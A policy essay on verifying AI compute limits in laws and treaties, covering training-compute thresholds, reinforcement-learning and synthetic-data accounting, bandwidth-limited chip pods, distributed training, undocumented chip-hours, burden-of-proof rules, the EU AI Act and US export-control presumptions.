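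backslashN considers the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. If a frontier model needs fewer operations, smaller clusters can train it, and inspectors may not be watching them. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

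Vladimir Nesov, who wrote the reply about Mythos and Fable, was less alarmed. Nesov argued that the important quantity is the computation required for the more dangerous capabilities. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. The operation count for Fable 5.0 and the efficiency gain are both guesses. Nesov had overestimated the computation used for some earlier Claude models and revised those estimates after Anthropic's disclosure.

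The disclosure weakens both kinds of rule. Under a use rule, a developer of a dangerous model can avoid having to declare anything by staying below the threshold. The 16-chip capacity rule would still put the 2,900 chips on the register, but inspectors would have many more sites to worry about.

### When inference is part of training

Even a well-chosen threshold depends on which operations count as training. In pre-training, nearly all the computation adjusts the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates many attempts at a task, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of software. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer's software uses the grades to adjust the parameters. Generating the attempts is the same computation as inference for a customer.

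It can also be the larger part. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion fragments, at two operations per parameter for each, and the developer trains it on the best tenth, at six:

generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Generation accounts for 77 per cent of the total. This stage would fall below a limit of 10²⁴ if the law counted only the adjustment of parameters, but would reach 2.6 times the limit if the law counted everything. The developer could also run generation in one building and adjust parameters in another, and the owner of the building used for generation could truthfully say that its chips had never changed a parameter.

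Synthetic data separates the two jobs even further. One model may write millions of worked solutions months before anyone trains another model on them, possibly at a different company. When the first model runs, perhaps nobody knows whether its output will become training data. DeepSeek's chips answer users' questions during the day. If the company later trained a model on a selection of those answers, a broad enough definition of training would retroactively cover some of the computing that produced them.

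The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer spent 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating data, its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the EU's method. In California, it could argue that its total was 9 × 10²⁵, just below the state's threshold.

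A narrow definition of training is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. A broad definition is harder to avoid, but it depends on how the developer intended to use the output, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the chips. Treaty drafters would probably do better to count all computation that produces a model's training material and require developers to record where that material came from, although developers would still be writing those records themselves.

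### Other triggers for a use rule

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds. MIRI cites a threefold annual fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a level that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about two years and 10²⁴ after about four. A threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering equally capable models, and each cut would bring in more developers. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without passing a new act.

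Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic tested the models in different configurations. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

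Kaplan would instead measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of AI development they perform. This kind of trigger depends on a model's abilities, whereas a capability-based declaration rule depends on the capacity of hardware. EU law already allows something similar, because the Commission can place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations under the stricter duties if its capabilities or impact justify it. These measurements track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but most of them come too late for a treaty that bans certain training runs, since nobody can test a model before it exists. They also depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to the company's internal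 systems and data, including figures on how it allocates its computing power, but a state hiding a training run would not grant that access.

Spending is a cruder trigger that regulators can check against accounts. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A developer could not escape such a rule just by using fewer operations, although falling costs would eventually bring its spending below the limit. A spending trigger is less promising for a treaty, because a government can fund a project from a secret budget and set any price it likes for its own chips.

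## The case for declaring capacity and varying duties by use

A weather centre and a laboratory that trains frontier models may own identical chips, and under a mixed rule both must declare them. The weather centre can then qualify for lighter duties by showing that its cluster cannot do regulated work or is not doing any. Supporters of this rule agree that inspectors can check hardware more easily than purpose, but they think it wasteful to monitor every large cluster as closely as the few that could train a dangerous model.

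An owner also gains less by lying about purpose than it would under a use rule. If the state in the dispute falsely says that its 8,000 chips model the weather, it may get fewer inspections than it should. But the register already lists the chips and their address, so inspectors know where to return if they become suspicious.

### Locate, exclude, verify

Scher and Thiergart divide the work into three steps: locate the chips, exclude those that could not support a large training run, and verify what the rest are doing.

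To locate the chips, states report which data centres house them and keep a registry of owners. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Cameras record the chips and the exits so that nobody can move hardware unnoticed between visits. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into the buildings.

The verifier then excludes hardware by the type and number of chips, to spare people whose hardware is very unlikely to matter, such as someone with a personal computer. Excluding a data centre still depends on a chip count that inspectors can confirm, so an owner can't get an exemption just by describing the site as small.

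Everything left over goes to the third step. The simplest way to prove that chips aren't training anything is to switch them off, but then they do no useful work either. Otherwise the operator can let a verifier re-run samples of its declared jobs, open its code to inspectors, or accept instruments that try to classify the work from outside. It then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

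Most of these methods try to show that the chips were busy with another job. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a dishonest operator might hide forbidden work in the difference between the computation a declared job needed and what the chips performed. Scher and Thiergart therefore see an advantage in proving that the chips could not have taken part in a large run. Such a proof would not depend on the operator's records being complete.

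### Pods of 128 chips

Suppose a company says that it uses its chips only to answer users' questions. It could support that claim by changing the cables.

When many groups of chips train one model together, each group processes different data, and then the groups combine their adjustments to the model's parameters. A full set of adjustments is about as large as the model. In text inference, a group receives a question and sends back an answer, both of which are tiny by comparison. A very slow connection between each group and the outside therefore barely affects inference but severely slows joint training.

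Scher and Thiergart work through an example with pods of 128 chips. Inside a pod, the chips exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more. Between the pod and everything else, the limit is 1 megabit per second. They base the numbers on Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024 and trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds, and each group then had to send one 16-bit number per parameter:

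405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

It had to receive the same amount. For inference, a pod needs an estimated maximum of 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

The limit has to be near the bottom of that gap because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator could send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. They want even that run to take about 100 times longer than with fast connections, since a government might readily accept a 20 per cent delay.

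| Traffic in each direction for one 128-chip pod | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 131,000 |
| Joint training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 |
| Proposed limit | 0.125 |
| Text inference | 0.085 |

The limit leaves inference only about 1.5 times the bandwidth it needs, but compression could probably widen that margin by cutting the estimate's 17 bits for each word fragment to less than one.

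A violator could also put different layers of one model in different pods and pass intermediate results between them. In the example, 128 pods connected this way could process about 12.5 word fragments per second, while Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million per second. Even with a hundredfold improvement, the violator would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta.

To rely on any of this, inspectors would have to check:

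- the switches that connect each pod to the rest of the building, and whether they are set to the slow mode
- the cables, since even a standard Ethernet cable usually carries at least 1 gigabit per second, a thousand times the limit
- the supply of networking equipment, in case someone has altered an approved part to run faster
- camera recordings from between visits
- hidden radio links, because a device as fast as a 5G phone could be enough to bring a pod into a joint run

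Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would not need to see the company's code, data or model, which are the things it most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in under two years, mostly with existing equipment.

A limit of 1 megabit per second would make pods a nuisance to run. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a faster connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. A violator could also use that faster connection to combine training results. At Meta's pace, however, a pod would go through about 28,000 training steps between fast connections, while the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite combined results at least every 500 steps. Images and video are a bigger problem because they may need more bandwidth than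 the limit allows. Some pods might have to serve only text, and any that handle video might need closer supervision.

### What a slow connection cannot rule out

The limit prevents pods from training together, but each pod can still train by itself. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need 63 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but less than eight months to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training. Pods of 128 therefore suit a treaty with a fairly high limit on training compute. Under the MIRI draft, pods would have to be closer to 16 chips. Pods of that size can hold many large models but serve users less efficiently.

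Pods could also contribute to training without adjusting any parameters. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, 77 per cent of the computation went into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. Ordinary pods could do that part and send out the text. Scher and Thiergart recognise that their limit would be much less effective if producing training material came to account for most of a model's cost.

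The weather centre can't use this proof. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere among many chips, which have to exchange values with their neighbours at every step, so it needs fast connections just as training does. Another possibility, from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is to restrict the chips' numerical precision. Weather models often use 64-bit numbers, and an H100 performs 64-bit arithmetic roughly 15 times more slowly than 16-bit arithmetic. But 8,000 chips restricted to 64 bits could still reach 10²⁴ operations in about eight weeks, so the centre would probably have to let inspectors see some of its work.

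### Why small sites are hard to exclude

Excluding sites by size fails if a state can split a large run among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, because the verifier can then infer little about the size of a run from the size of one building that may be hosting part of it.

The reductions in communication that pushed the pod limit so low also make it possible to train a model across several sites. Sites can work separately for longer before they combine results, and can compress what they send. Nobody has publicly shown how well this works for the largest models. In the studies that Scher and Thiergart cite, a very small model lost almost no performance, while one with about a billion parameters did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart still conclude that it may be difficult to exclude even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips.

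*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the tactic to structuring, in which criminals split a large sum into deposits small enough to escape a bank's reporting rules. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who sees AI compute as one more form of distributed computing. On that view, a regulator would need complete control of such systems everywhere, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

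That objection would be very strong if ordinary computers could train frontier models, but for now this requires specialised chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes several responses that stop well short of controlling all computing. A treaty could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the MIRI draft does. If that failed, it could lower the number of chips an owner may keep unmonitored, but this would affect more owners and make tracking more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfers between sites, although a competent state might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also search for secret projects directly. Barnett accepts that the whole approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

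### Verifying everything above a threshold

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, starts from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate an agreement, someone must control it. All compute above the threshold needs verification, whatever its owner says it is for. Proof of a permitted use lets the owner keep the chips running but doesn't exempt them from verification. If the checks leave too much doubt, the last resort is to shut the facility down.

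Koopmanschap and Barten split treaty enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored ones, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. In their analysis, the search for undeclared chips is the first to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Monitoring costs more but still works, because inspectors deal with each chip individually, and tracking new chips still works because so few factories make them.

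A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The paper cites a classifier by Joshua Clymer, designed to detect data centres in satellite images, that found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size.

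Distributed training creates a problem for the mixed rule. The verifier has to account for sites with 5,000 chips or fewer, which it is likely to miss if their owners don't declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. If a state had secretly collected 1 per cent of them, and each matched an H100, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. The rule's tiers would not cover those chips, because they apply only to declared clusters.

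Some of the proposals the paper compares also vary duties by capacity. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both license clusters above one size and prohibit them above a larger size. The MIRI draft has a single threshold for monitoring and no upper limit on a cluster's size.

| Proposal | Licensed or monitored above (H100-equivalents) | Prohibited above |
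|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | no limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

### Do tiers bring purpose claims back?

Someone who prefers a pure capacity rule can object that states will still argue about a cluster's purpose, but to settle which tier it belongs in rather than whether they had to declare it.

The draft treaty is open to this objection because it would vary inspections by a site's national security sensitivity as well as its likely use. A military site, where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden run, might get more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues insist that the treaty's technical body must still verify such sites, and admit that different treatment could damage the agreement if other parties think it unfair.

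Defenders of tiers can reply that a lighter duty should depend on a physical condition wherever possible. A company with slow cables, for example, can qualify for one without convincing anyone of its good intentions. Some arms control treaties have similarly let a weapon count for less if it has a particular visible design feature. National security sensitivity has no such physical sign, so it is a good reason to change who inspects a site and with what instruments, but a poor reason to accept weaker evidence.

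Physical conditions can change too. Scher and Thiergart concede that a government that decided to leave the treaty could reconnect its pods quite easily. Cameras would record the change, so the other parties would have some warning. A plain count of chips would not prevent such a break either, and it might give no warning if the chips stayed where they were.

A more serious difficulty is that lighter duties for inference make sense only while inference is fairly harmless. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, a pod designed to permit inference would be an ideal place to run it. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models were doing, even on small clusters. In August 2026 Barnett still judged that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, and would have let people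 keep running them.

### Everyone still has to declare

Advocates of a use rule make the opposite complaint, that declaring capacity burdens some operators too heavily. A film studio that will never train a frontier model still has to file a declaration, and perhaps admit an inspector to confirm that it qualifies for the lighter tier. Even in that tier, a company that only runs models to generate text might have to accept cameras, special switches and metal cages, while a use rule limited to training would impose no duties on it. Listing a secret military site on the register may itself do harm that fewer inspections afterwards would not undo.

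Supporters usually reply that a declaration is a small burden and that the threshold can exempt small owners. Baker and colleagues confine their verification proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones, though they would still look for large collections of chips spread over many places. The reply is weaker if distributed training forces the threshold down to a few hundred chips or, as in the MIRI draft, to 16.

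The strength of this argument also depends on whom the rule is meant to catch. A national regulator, which faces less elaborate deception and can expect whistleblowers, might exempt most owners and still do fairly well. Rival governments have much less reason to trust each other's lists of exemptions.

Small owners could at least have more time to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty might require states to declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This schedule would match the order in which intelligence agencies could find the clusters. But it would also give a state with 5,000 chips in each of 20 buildings at least 40 days to hide them.

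## Who must prove what a cluster was used for

Suppose the state in the dispute asks for lighter duties under a mixed rule and hands over job logs for its 8,000 weather chips that cover only 46 weeks of the year. In the other six weeks, at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for training. There is no evidence either way about whether they trained a model in that time. Whether the state gets the lighter duties therefore depends on who has to prove how the chips were used, and the drafters have to settle that before anyone knows which states will have gaps in their logs.

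### Burden, standard and presumption

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The state would lose the lighter duties because of the six-week gap only if it, rather than the accusing government, carried the burden. Lawyers also separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and a treaty could assign these to different parties. The state would then have to hand over its logs, and the accusing government would have to convince the treaty's technical body that a violation took place.

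The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence has to be, can matter as much as who carries the burden. Civil courts in Britain and the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, while their criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the technical body thinks it 80 per cent likely that the chips were forecasting the weather during the gap. If the standard is "more likely than not", the state will win whether the accuser has to prove training or the state has to prove forecasting. But if the state has to make the body 95 per cent sure that the chips were forecasting, it will lose on the same evidence.

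A presumption lets a decision-maker infer one fact from proof of another. Most presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that the party concerned can disprove them. In many countries, for example, a court will presume that someone missing for seven years is dead unless there is evidence that they are alive. A conclusive presumption cannot be rebutted. English law conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, however much evidence the prosecution has.

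For compute, a rebuttable presumption might treat the six undocumented weeks as training until the state showed what the chips were doing. A conclusive presumption might treat any cluster of 8,000 AI chips as a training cluster regardless of the state's evidence. The cluster's purpose would then be irrelevant, so the rule would work much like a capability-based one. Drafters can also limit what evidence they accept as a rebuttal. The draft treaty does this for broken chips, which an owner can remove from the register only with a certificate of destruction.

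### Counting undocumented compute as training

No published proposal appears to state explicitly that undocumented compute counts as training. Baker and colleagues come closest, in a footnote about states that refuse to cooperate with verification. They suggest that other states could presume a refusal to indicate a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. Both options address a state that shuts out inspectors, whereas the state with the six-week gap may have let them in and given them everything it had. The draft treaty allows chips to be kept switched off when checks on their use are inconclusive, so the owner bears the consequences of the doubt, but no one is accused of training.

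The rule follows fairly directly from compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart describe. An operator adds up the uses of its chips that a verifier has confirmed and compares the total with everything the chips could have done. It then argues that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. The operator needs this argument only if the verifier treats unexplained time as possible training.

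Compute accounting also needs a total of chip-hours to subtract from, and the presumption can't apply to hours on chips that nobody has counted. The presumption therefore works only alongside a capability-based or mixed declaration.

Drafters must also say what counts as documentation. A log entry reading "weather model, 4,000 chips, 36 hours" is easy to keep but also easy to invent. Scher and Thiergart describe much fuller records for training runs, including the data, the settings, the random seed and copies of the model saved along the way, so that someone else could repeat part of the run and compare the results. They think operators could set up such registries within a year. A way to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trust might take one to five years to develop.

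Some other uses are easier to prove. A cryptocurrency miner produces answers that are very hard to find but very easy to check, so each accepted answer is evidence of the computing behind it. An operator can use electricity readings to prove that chips were switched off, provided that it doesn't also control the meter. A weather centre is somewhere in between, because its published forecasts show that it ran a weather model but not how many chips the model needed.

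### The account for 20,000 H100s

The calculation itself is short. To stay within a limit, an operator must show that

unexplained chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × assumed utilisation ≤ permitted FLOP

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. If the number of unexplained chips changes during the year, the operator adds up the unexplained chip-hours and converts them to chip-seconds.

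For all the chips in the dispute, taken as 20,000 H100s and left unexplained for a whole year, the left-hand side at 40 per cent utilisation is

20,000 × 31,536,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A limit of 10²⁶ is 40 per cent of that, so the operator may leave up to 40 per cent of its chip-hours unexplained and must document the other 60 per cent. If the verifier assumes the chips could have run at peak speed, their possible output rises to 6.2 × 10²⁶ and the operator must document 84 per cent.

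| Permitted FLOP | Share to document at 40% utilisation | Share to document at full peak speed | Whole-cluster gap that uses up the limit at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 60% | 84% | 146 days |
| 10²⁵ | 96% | 98.4% | 15 days |
| 10²⁴ | 99.6% | 99.84% | 35 hours |

Under a limit of 10²⁶, an operator at 40 per cent utilisation could lose every record from January to April through carelessness and still pass. At 10²⁴, the draft treaty's limit, a log server that failed over a long weekend could put the operator in breach. The draft's reporting level of 10²² would allow a gap of only 21 minutes, and probably no large data centre could meet that standard for a year.

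Small clusters need far less paperwork. A hundred H100s would take about 293 days to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, so their owner would have to document their use for only about a fifth of the year. The presumption therefore requires the most paperwork from large sites, which are also the most likely to have staff for record-keeping.

### Choices that change the result

An operator will want the verifier to assume low utilisation, because the verifier will then attribute fewer operations to the unexplained hours. A violator will want the same thing and then try to exceed the assumed rate. If the verifier assumed 40 per cent and the violator reached 50 per cent, the violator could perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations in the time the verifier thought was enough for only 10²⁶. The full-peak column is plausible, though it looks harsh, because MIRI's calculations assume half of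 the H100's 8-bit speed, which equals its full 16-bit speed.

Inspectors could also start from the number of chips a violation would require. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper by Yonadav Shavit on monitoring large training runs, calculates the minimum by dividing the run's total operations by what one chip can do in the available time. Shavit assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, roughly its full 16-bit peak. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days needs at least 3,900 chips. If an operator's records accounted for all but at most 3,000 of its chips at any time, it could show that it had not done such a run in 30 days. But 3,000 chips could still have done the run in 39 days, so the records clear the operator only if the verifier also has a reason to rule out slower runs.

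The accounting period can open another loophole, because a limit on training applies to a run, and a run can begin in one year and end in the next. If the account reset every January, the operator of the 20,000 chips could leave the last 146 days of one year and the first 146 days of the next unexplained, and use them for a single run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The drafters could prevent this by having the unexplained balance carry forward for as long as a run might plausibly last.

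Checking each cluster separately can miss a run spread across several. Ten 20,000-H100 sites could each leave nearly 10²⁶ operations unexplained, so a state able to spread a run across them would have almost 10²⁷ to use. If all ten had to share one allowance of 10²⁶, each would get 10²⁵ and have to document about 96 per cent of its time. Large states would find this burdensome and might reasonably object that their private companies don't share chips with each other, though the verifier would have to take their word for that.

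Even documented hours can include undeclared operations, because chips repeat some calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The undeclared 5 × 10²⁴ operations are five times the draft treaty's limit on training, enough to hide a second model. A verifier who counts hours will treat the whole period as explained, but counting operations will leave a third of them unexplained even when the operator's account is honest. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation that a given workload could achieve on a given cluster as an open problem. Until that can be done, operator and verifier will disagree about how many operations are unexplained, as well as what they were for.

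### How many of the accused would be innocent

Treating a gap in the records as proof of training would probably produce far more false accusations than correct ones, because bad records are likely to be much more common than violations. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 clusters and five of them are breaking it. Serious gaps appear in the records of 90 per cent of the violators and 10 per cent of the honest operators. The rule would then correctly accuse four or five violators and falsely accuse about 100 honest operators. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly favourable to the rule, since they make gaps nine times as common among violators.

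Inspectors would expect to flag 4.5 of the five violators and 99.5 of the 995 honest clusters. If the treaty treated each gap as a breach, about 96 per cent of those 104 findings would be wrong.

Even if every violator had a serious gap in its records, the share of flagged clusters that are violators would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Better records among honest operators would raise it much more. If only 1 per cent of them had serious gaps, inspectors would flag about 14 clusters, and nearly a third would be violators. A treaty body might therefore gain more from teaching weather centres to back up their logs than from harsher penalties.

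A gap is more worrying where inspectors already have grounds for suspicion. If intelligence reports suggested a one-in-three chance that a state was using a particular cluster to cheat, finding a serious gap there would raise that chance to about 82 per cent. Inspectors found 8,000 more chips than the state in the dispute had declared, so it would be under more suspicion than a randomly chosen weather centre. It would be in a better position if it had declared all 20,000.

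### Opening an inquiry or establishing a breach

On the invented figures, the presumption works much better as a reason to investigate than as a verdict. It cuts the number of clusters that need a close look from 1,000 to about 104 and misses only one violator in ten. An honest operator on the list has to answer questions and perhaps admit an inspector, which is a manageable burden. Sanctioning every operator on the list without further investigation would punish about a hundred innocent ones.

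A treaty could make the consequences of the gap more serious as evidence accumulated. The gap alone could oblige the operator to explain it. If the explanation was poor, the technical body could reduce the unmonitored work the cluster was allowed to do, or have the cluster switched off temporarily. A finding that the state had trained a forbidden model would need evidence of the training, such as a witness or part of the model. Each step would require a higher standard of proof than the last because a mistake would do more harm.

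Drafters can also make missing records a violation in themselves. Tax authorities similarly refuse a deduction when the taxpayer has lost the receipts, so the taxpayer owes more tax but isn't convicted of fraud. A state that lost six weeks of logs could pay a fine, or lose its lighter duties for a year, without any finding that it had secretly trained a model.

An inquiry may never end. If the state's logs are really gone, it can answer every question honestly without closing the gap. The treaty therefore has to say what happens when an inquiry finds nothing either way. Keeping the operator under suspicion indefinitely would in effect treat the presumption as proof of a breach, but if the inquiry lapses after, say, six months, a violator only has to wait. One option is to close the inquiry but deduct the unexplained operations from the number the operator may leave unexplained in future.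 This would protect the limit on training somewhat better the next time, but it would do nothing about a model that already existed.

Automatic penalties would remove the distinction. A chip that shut itself down whenever its records were incomplete would act on the presumption before anyone heard the operator's explanation. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

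### The EU's presumption about capable models

Lawmakers can give a developer the burden of proof without treating it as a wrongdoer, as the EU's AI Act does. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. This presumption brings the developer extra duties but no penalty for crossing the threshold.

Under Article 52, a developer notifying the European Commission may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it passed the threshold. The developer might show, for example, that it used an enormous amount of computation on a model with narrow abilities. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". If the Commission finds them too weak, it rejects them and the heavier duties apply. The developer therefore loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

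Below 10²⁵, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission, which must use the model's abilities, its number of users and similar criteria to justify imposing the heavier duties. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The threshold therefore serves more to assign the burden of proof than to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

This arrangement is reasonable because the developer knows its own model and can test it. A weather centre can't test its chips to find out what they were used for months ago. The EU presumption also depends on an operation count that the developer reports, so the Commission can't apply it to a training run that the developer hides. The compute presumption would start from a count of chips, which inspectors can establish for themselves, and would then hold missing records against the operator. That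 would make it better suited to a treaty between rivals, but also much harder on an honest operator with poor records.

### The American presumption about advanced chips

US export controls contain a presumption much closer to the one about undocumented compute, because officials created it for cases where the paperwork might be false. It applies to foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, and to the firms that package the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency in the Commerce Department, restricts chips above certain levels of total processing performance and performance density. But a foundry may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the customer may misstate the performance, the contract may forbid the foundry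 to study the design file, and even the file may not be enough to determine the performance.

BIS had first required foundries to treat any chip or product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. The foundry had to investigate and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for advice or a licence. BIS concluded that this was not working well enough, since some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the transistor threshold and have another firm package it into a faster product.

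The January 2025 rule replaced the inquiry with a presumption that has legal force. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip falls into the restricted category and that its designer intended or marketed it for data centres. They then need a licence to export it unless they can overcome the presumption. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to do so:

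- The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status and attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the number of transistors.

The designer route depends on trust in a particular company. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the designer must supply a datasheet or other statement of the chip's performance. To gain approved status, it applies to BIS to be listed. Another law firm, WSGR, describes an easier temporary status for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States. These designers must have no parent company in an embargoed country and must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. From 31 December 2026, they must also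 apply for approval, and their temporary status will last only 180 days. BIS (2026) postponed both changes from 13 April.

The other two routes depend on the chip. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and whoever packages the chip can check its transistor count. The usual limit is 30 billion, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Small designers without approved status relied mainly on these routes. BIS had in effect asked the foundries to prove something they could find out, which is a good principle for drafting a presumption about compute.

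In November 2026 BIS closed both transistor-count routes to some designers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mostly deals with other controls, reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that a designer can also lose a route because of where its parent company is headquartered. It reports that the change covers designers based in, or owned from, China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. For a designer in any of these places, only approved or authorised status will now overcome the presumption.

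The reason, 이 explains, was a fear that Chinese owners would set up shell companies in South-East Asia, divide their designs into chips below the transistor limit, and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries, all while reporting correct transistor counts. As a result, a true and verifiable transistor count no longer helps an honest small designer in Singapore unless the designer also has the right status. The designer can still apply for that status or for a licence, so the presumption is not conclusive, but it has become much harder to rebut.

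The same could happen with a treaty on compute. Once the treaty specified which documents would clear a cluster, violators would arrange their work to produce them. The technical body would then demand more proof, which small honest operators would probably find harder to supply than a government with a secret project would.

### Whether operators should carry the burden

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on operators is that they have the records. A weather centre can look up which jobs its chips ran on a given day much more easily than a foreign inspector can work it out. If the accuser had to prove that a cluster was used for training, an operator would gain by keeping bad records or deleting them. Putting the burden on the operator makes missing records count against it, which gives it a reason to keep them. Courts sometimes use the same reasoning when they assume that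 a document would have hurt the case of the person who destroyed it.

However, a cluster's operator may not know what it was used for. A cloud company can show who rented 4,000 chips and for how long, but perhaps not what the customer ran on them. A treaty would put the burden of proof on the state, which would pass it to the cloud company, which would have to get the answer from the customer. The American chip rules suggest asking each party only for facts it can check. The cloud company could document the rental, and the customer could document the job. The chip hours would count as explained only if the two accounts matched.

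Operators can fairly object that nobody can prove a negative. A state cannot search every disk it owns to show that none has ever held a forbidden model. Compute accounting makes the demand more manageable because a cluster has a fixed number of chip-hours, and an operator can in principle account for all of them. Proving that the chips did something else for 96 per cent of the year is tedious but possible, while proving it for 99.84 per cent may not be. A lower limit on training requires the operator to account for more of the year, which brings the presumption closer to the impossible demand that its critics describe.

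Lost records are common, and the law has to allow for them. Iraq's failure to account for old weapons before the 2003 invasion is the best-known example of missing records being mistaken for evidence of a hidden arsenal. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring operators to file a digital fingerprint of their logs every day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files. It reveals nothing about their contents, but it would no longer match if somebody changed them. It would not restore a lost log, but it would show that the operator had kept one at the time and whether any copy found later was unchanged.

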